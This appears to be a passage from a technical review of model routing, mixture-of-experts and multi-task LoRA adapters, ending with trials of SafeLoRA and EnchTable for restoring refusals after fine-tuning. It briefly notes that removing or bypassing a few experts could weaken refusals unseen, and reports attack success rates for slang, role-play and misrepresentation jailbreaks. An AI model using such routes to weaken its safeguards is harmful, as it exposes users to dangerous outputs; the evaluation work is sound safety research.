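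The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each router gained over the best single model. One router used the dataset a problem came from, and the other looked for similar problems among earlier examples.

| Specialists | Threshold | Router | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, light training | 10% | Dataset | −0.5 | |
| Two, stronger training | 10% | Dataset | −0.9 | −2.8 to +0.7 |
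| Two, stronger training | 70% | Dataset | +1.9 | 0.0 to +4.0 |
| Four, stronger training | 70% | Similar problems | +3.8 | +0.5 to +6.8 |

The stronger training produced real specialists, but they helped a router only at the high threshold. At the 10% threshold, a model needs only two correct answers out of 16 on a problem, and the geometry specialist achieved this on more problems than the other specialist in both datasets. The other specialist did better on its own dataset only at thresholds of 50% and above.

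Even the gain of 3.8 points is tentative, because it was the only one of 36 comparisons whose interval was entirely above zero, and chance alone would likely produce about one such result. More encouragingly, all six router results at the 70% threshold were positive.

A simple formula shows how accurate a router must be:

Router's gain = perfect router's gain − (share of problems where the choice matters × router's error rate on them)

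The router's choice matters when one model meets the threshold and another does not. For the two strongly trained specialists at the 10% threshold, this was true of 13.0% of problems, and a perfect router would have gained 5.4 points. To gain anything, the router therefore had to be wrong on less than 42% of these problems (5.4 ÷ 13.0), but it was wrong on 49%. At the 70% threshold, the limit was 33%, and it was wrong on 18%.

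Routers can do better when the right specialist is easier to predict. Cakiroglu and colleagues altered some results so that a fixed feature of each problem determined which model did best on it. A router then recovered 7.9 of a possible 14.6 points.

A good router can also meet a threshold that random choice between models, discussed earlier, would miss. If one specialist solves a problem 90% of the time and another 30%, choosing between them at random solves it 60% of the time, below the 70% threshold. A router that always picks the first would reach 90%. But the experiments compared routers with the best single specialist, not with one model trained on both datasets, so they do not show whether routing is better than joint training.

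### New ways to fail

Routing between models adds a possible error before the chosen model starts to answer. A router can raise average coverage while sending some requests to a specialist that handles them badly. The dataset router's task was unusually easy because each problem came with a label showing its source. User requests have no such label, and many involve several domains.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, so experts that mostly serve a small language may get little training. That language can also depend heavily on them. Zheng and colleagues removed the 128 experts they had selected for Bengali, about 2% of all the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Bengali question-answering score fell from 54.2 to 1.0, and the Telugu score fell from 60.4 to 7.8, although they had not chosen the experts for Telugu. Performance in English did not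 get worse. A developer who removed experts to save memory and tested only in English could miss this damage. Safety behaviour may also depend on a few experts. If so, damaging or bypassing them could weaken refusals without changing other scores.

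## Trials of adapters and other task-specific parameters

A mixture of experts usually gets its separate sub-networks in pretraining. Leaving a finished model unchanged and training a small adapter for each task takes less compute. Separate adapters prevent training on one task from harming the others, but also from helping them. In two recent trials, tasks that shared one adapter scored up to 1.7 points lower than tasks with their own, and new training methods recovered most or all of that loss on average. Adapters can still weaken a model's refusals, and methods for restoring them work far better on some models than on others.

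### How LoRA works

The commonest kind of adapter comes from *LoRA* (2021), whose title is short for "low-rank adaptation". A layer normally multiplies its input by a weight matrix, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

Output = W × input + B × A × input

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 16 columns of 4,096, so LoRA trains only 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the number in W. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

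Each row of A turns the input into a single number. The adapter multiplies the matching column of B by that number and adds the result to the layer's output. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, the developer can add B × A to W so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

An adapter's rank limits how much tasks can share it. Suppose French needs feature 1 to raise output 1, and Chinese needs feature 2 to raise output 2. A rank-1 adapter computes only one number from the input. It can make the full change for French and none for Chinese, or it can respond to both features by raising both outputs halfway. The second option gives each language half the change it needs and an equally large change it does not need. A rank-2 adapter can make both changes in full. This is a small case of the limit in Khan's bound on shared capacity.

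### One adapter per task, or one for all

If every task has its own adapter, training the Chinese adapter doesn't change the model's French outputs, because French requests use only the fixed weights and the French adapter. Storage is rarely a problem. Fifteen rank-16 adapters add about 12% to the size of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

The main drawback of giving each task its own adapter is lost transfer between tasks, which matters most for tasks with little data. The system also has to identify which task each request belongs to, and some requests belong to several. For example, a user might ask a model to translate a contract into French and check the arithmetic in it. Using only the translation adapter leaves out the mathematics training, and adding the two adapters together is a form of merging, which can itself cause interference.

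Languages suit this approach because software can usually identify the language of a text. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (2022) gave each language its own small modules from the start of pretraining and shared most of the other parameters. It added languages later by freezing the shared parameters and training only new modules, with no measurable drop in performance.

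*CD-LoRA* (2026) describes other designs that share part of the adapter. In "multi-head" versions, all tasks share A but each has its own B. In other versions, a learned router combines several adapters for each input. The combination depends on the input, so the developer cannot add the adapters to W in advance, and every answer takes extra computation.

Choosing a rank is also harder for a shared adapter. In a trial on a robot-control model, *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) found that the effect of rank varied more between tasks when the model trained on them together than when it trained on each separately.

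### Removing conflicts inside a shared adapter

*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradient conflict does more harm in LoRA than in full fine-tuning, because LoRA leaves fewer dimensions in which updates for different tasks can avoid interfering with each other. Its method, Ortho-LoRA, applies PCGrad's correction separately to LoRA's two low-rank matrices, A and B.

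Treating A and B separately can make a difference even when two tasks agree overall. Suppose the inner product of their gradients is −2 over the parameters in A and +3 over those in B. The total is +1, so ordinary PCGrad does nothing. Ortho-LoRA removes the conflict in A and leaves B unchanged, which raises the total to +3. To first order, a step for one task then helps the other three times as much.

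They tested it on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using rank-8 adapters. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrased questions and classifying sentiment.

| Training | Inference | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 87.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| Shared adapter | 85.9 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 88.4 |
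| Shared adapter with Ortho-LoRA | 87.1 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 89.6 |

Sharing lowered scores by 1.5 points on average, and Ortho-LoRA recovered 1.2 of those points, or 80%. The paper's abstract gives 95%, which the results do not support. With Ortho-LoRA, all three tasks scored within 0.3 points of their single-task baselines.

Raising the rank to 32 also helped, bringing the average for ordinary sharing to 89.2 and closing about half of the gap. But this shared adapter has a third more parameters than the three separate ones combined and still scored lower, so lack of capacity is probably not the whole cause.

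Yang and colleagues describe one learning rate for every method and no search for better task weights, so a well-tuned shared adapter might have closed more of the gap. Early tests of PCGrad had the same weakness. They also did not test ordinary PCGrad, so it is unclear whether treating A and B separately helped. Training took 1.4 times as long.

### Splitting a model by ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, doubt that tasks can be fully separated. They found that most of the neurons and parameters that were active for one task were active for others too, even in models with several LoRA experts. Their method, BADIT, therefore gives experts to groups of parameters that work together, which they call basic abilities:

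1. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces and orders them by size.
2. The 32 largest pieces become eight experts of four pieces each, and the rest of the matrix stays fixed.
3. A router chooses four of the eight experts.
4. During training, BADIT regroups the pieces so that gradients within an expert point in similar directions, while those of different experts are nearly perpendicular.

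The trial covered 15 tasks, three each in question answering, information extraction, sentiment analysis, summarization and dialogue, with at most 1,000 training examples per task. Most scores measure overlap with a reference answer. The paper reports each method's score after joint training and the difference between that score and the one from training on each task alone. The single-task averages below are calculated from those two figures.

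| Model | LoRA, single-task | LoRA, joint | BADIT, single-task | BADIT, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 53.02 | 51.72 | 52.90 | 53.60 |
| Llama3-3B | 50.30 | 50.07 | 50.84 | 51.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.55 | 53.31 | 54.31 | 55.22 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.60 | 52.58 | 53.96 | 54.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.88 | 54.22 | 54.95 | 55.87 |
| Gemma2-9B | 56.51 | 55.16 | 56.81 | 57.35 |

Joint training lowered the average score of all six models with ordinary LoRA, but raised it by 0.5 to 0.9 points with BADIT. The joint BADIT models matched or beat the LoRA models trained on single tasks, so by that standard BADIT eliminated the loss from joint training.

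Extra capacity does not seem to explain this. LoRAMoE, an earlier method, scored 1.9 points lower on average than BADIT with the same number and rank of experts. Turning off the regrouping step lowered BADIT's score by 1.0 to 1.3 points in the three models where Wang and colleagues tried it. Their explanation, that tasks have conflicting gradients on shared parameters, is less certain, because in their own measurements most parameters had gradients with the same sign across tasks.

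The paper gives scores for individual tasks only for staged training. In one such run on Qwen3-8B, BADIT finished with an average of 49.96 and LoRAMoE with 48.43. BADIT did better on 11 tasks and worse on four. On one information-extraction task, BADIT scored 55.3 and LoRAMoE 70.0, although that test had only 43 examples. BADIT's scores on earlier tasks still fell by 6 to 10 points on average by the end of staged training, compared with 9 to 13 for LoRA.

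### Is it better to separate tasks or bring them together?

Liu, Chang and Wu (2025), in *From Isolation to Alignment*, argue that designs with several adapters do well mainly because they have more parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ten categories of task and tested it on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. HydraLoRA, which has one shared A matrix, several B matrices and a router, scored 49.12. A single ordinary adapter scored 43.21 at rank 4 but 49.51 at rank 10, where it had about as many trained parameters as HydraLoRA. The results were similar with a 14-billion-parameter model.

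They then added a loss that makes the shared adapter represent different tasks in similar ways, rather than separating the tasks. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on eight reasoning tasks, the average score rose from 76.48 with ordinary LoRA to 80.06, and all eight tasks improved. These comparisons are between models trained on all the tasks together, so they do not show whether any task was still below its single-task baseline.

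Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, offer a way to reconcile the two approaches. They split trained adapters into pieces by size and compared them across tasks. The largest fifth of the pieces were 89% aligned, while the smallest half were 3% aligned, so tasks seem to share the large pieces and differ in the small ones. Mildly pushing whole adapters to be perpendicular raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but pushing harder lowered it, probably because this also broke up what the tasks shared. Their method, mtLoRA, separates mainly the small pieces, and it beat HydraLoRA by an average of 2.3 points on four benchmarks with 15 to 27 tasks.

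They also show that the simplest approach, averaging the adapters, can fail badly with many tasks. On a set of vision tasks, accuracy was 88.2% with five tasks and 2.0% with 15. Averaging dilutes each adapter, so this is a failure of merging rather than of joint training.

Ortho-LoRA has the clearest per-task results on keeping both breadth and performance on each task, but only for three tasks and a very small model. BADIT has the best evidence for larger models and more tasks, but only for average performance. Neither trial included inputs chosen to cause errors or requests that combine tasks. Tian and colleagues suggest that their router could apply a brainstorming adapter and a factual one to different parts of the same internal state, but this is an illustration, not a result.

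### Adapters and safety

Keeping adapters separate does not protect a model's refusals. A harmful request sent to a model with a mathematics adapter still passes through that adapter, so any damage the adapter has done to safety affects the response. Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs on harmless data showed that such damage can be serious.

Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed correcting the adapter after training. Their method, SafeLoRA, subtracts a model's weights before chat and safety training from its weights afterward and treats the difference as the direction of safety. If the adapter's change to a layer fits that direction poorly, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the change that lies along it.

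In a simplified version with two parameters, suppose the safety direction is (1, 0) and the minimum cosine similarity is 0.5. An adapter change of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95, so it stays as it is. A change of (1, 3) has a similarity of only 0.32, so its second component is discarded, leaving (1, 0). If that component held what the adapter had learned about mathematics, the model loses that too. This is a real risk because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of safety training also affect other skills.

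Hsu and colleagues reported that, with their method, models stayed about as safe as the original even after training on purely harmful data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested the method on harmless data, using four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They sent each model 1,840 harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. The table shows results, in percentages, for the 8-billion-parameter models with the settings that gave each method its highest task accuracy.

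| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama, science reasoning | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama, multiple-choice science | 85.6 | 85.6 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Llama, yes-or-no questions | 90.8 | 90.7 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
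| Qwen, science reasoning | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Qwen, multiple-choice science | 91.0 | 91.8 | 35.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen, yes-or-no questions | 91.3 | 90.9 | 7.1 | 8.2 |

SafeLoRA made the models safer in only half of these cases. Across all four models, it lowered the harmful-answer rate in 11 of 16 cases and raised it in five. A developer can choose settings for safety instead, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama on mathematics, the safest version gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests but scored 49.7%, barely above the 45.9% it scored before fine-tuning.

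### How the measurement changes the verdict

Some of the harmful-answer rates are inflated because they count incoherent answers as harmful. After training on multiple-choice science, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a rate of 48.7%. The training had taught it to answer with a single letter, and it often did the same when asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard labelled many of these useless answers unsafe. SafeLoRA cut the rate to 5.8%, partly by making the answers coherent again, so the fall overstates the gain in safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence as well as safety.

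The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was clearly safer than the original on one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

The results also depend on the judge. One judge looked for harmful content and another for compliance with the request. During training on general instructions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's harmful-content rate fell while its compliance rate rose. Both results can be right, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with safe advice. The judges agreed more closely on larger models.

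The results also depend on the length of training. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then improved, so a study that stops early may report damage that a longer run would partly undo. The researchers left out the harmless half of XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, so a method that made the models refuse everything would have looked very safe.

### Adding a safety update to a finished model

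Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, take a different approach and add safety to a model after fine-tuning:

1. Take a safe model with the same architecture and train a copy of it on harmful answers.
2. Subtract the harmful copy's weights from the safe model's. The difference is the safety update.
3. Scale the update to a tenth of the length of the change that fine-tuning made to the target model.
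4. Shrink it further in layers where it overlaps with that change.
5. Add the result to the target model's weights.

The same safety update works for any model with that architecture, so the developer trains it only once. The table shows results for three specialised models, each with 8 billion parameters, with the version of EnchTable that changes only the attention layers. All figures are percentages.

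| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, EnchTable | Unsafe, SafeLoRA | Task score, original | Task score, EnchTable | Task score, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 0.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 3.0 |
| Medicine | 8.3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 56.9 |

EnchTable made all three models much safer but lowered their task scores by 2 to 4 points. SafeLoRA left the mathematics model nearly unusable, but this was a harsh test because its designers meant it for LoRA adapters, not for models like these. When Wu and colleagues trained a coding model with LoRA, 2.7% of its answers were unsafe with SafeLoRA and 5.1% with EnchTable. Its coding score was less than one point lower with SafeLoRA.

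EnchTable also worked less well on some architectures. It cut the unsafe rate from 32.4% to 5.4% in a Qwen model and from 64.8% to 15.0% in a Mistral model. The size of the update also mattered. In the coding model, the unsafe rate stayed below the researchers' safety threshold only when the update was about 10–14% of the magnitude of the fine-tuning change. A larger update made the model less safe again.

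Unlike most of the trials in this section, the EnchTable trial included inputs designed to defeat the model's safeguards. EnchTable kept unsafe answers below 10% when attackers used slang, misspellings or role play. Against a persuasion technique called misrepresentation, it reduced the rate of unsafe answers in the coding and mathematics models from over 80% to between 25% and 45%. None of the eleven evaluation datasets tested whether the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from models that refuse too much. Each model also specialised in one field, so it is unknown whether a single safety update would work as well in a model trained on coding, mathematics and medicine together.
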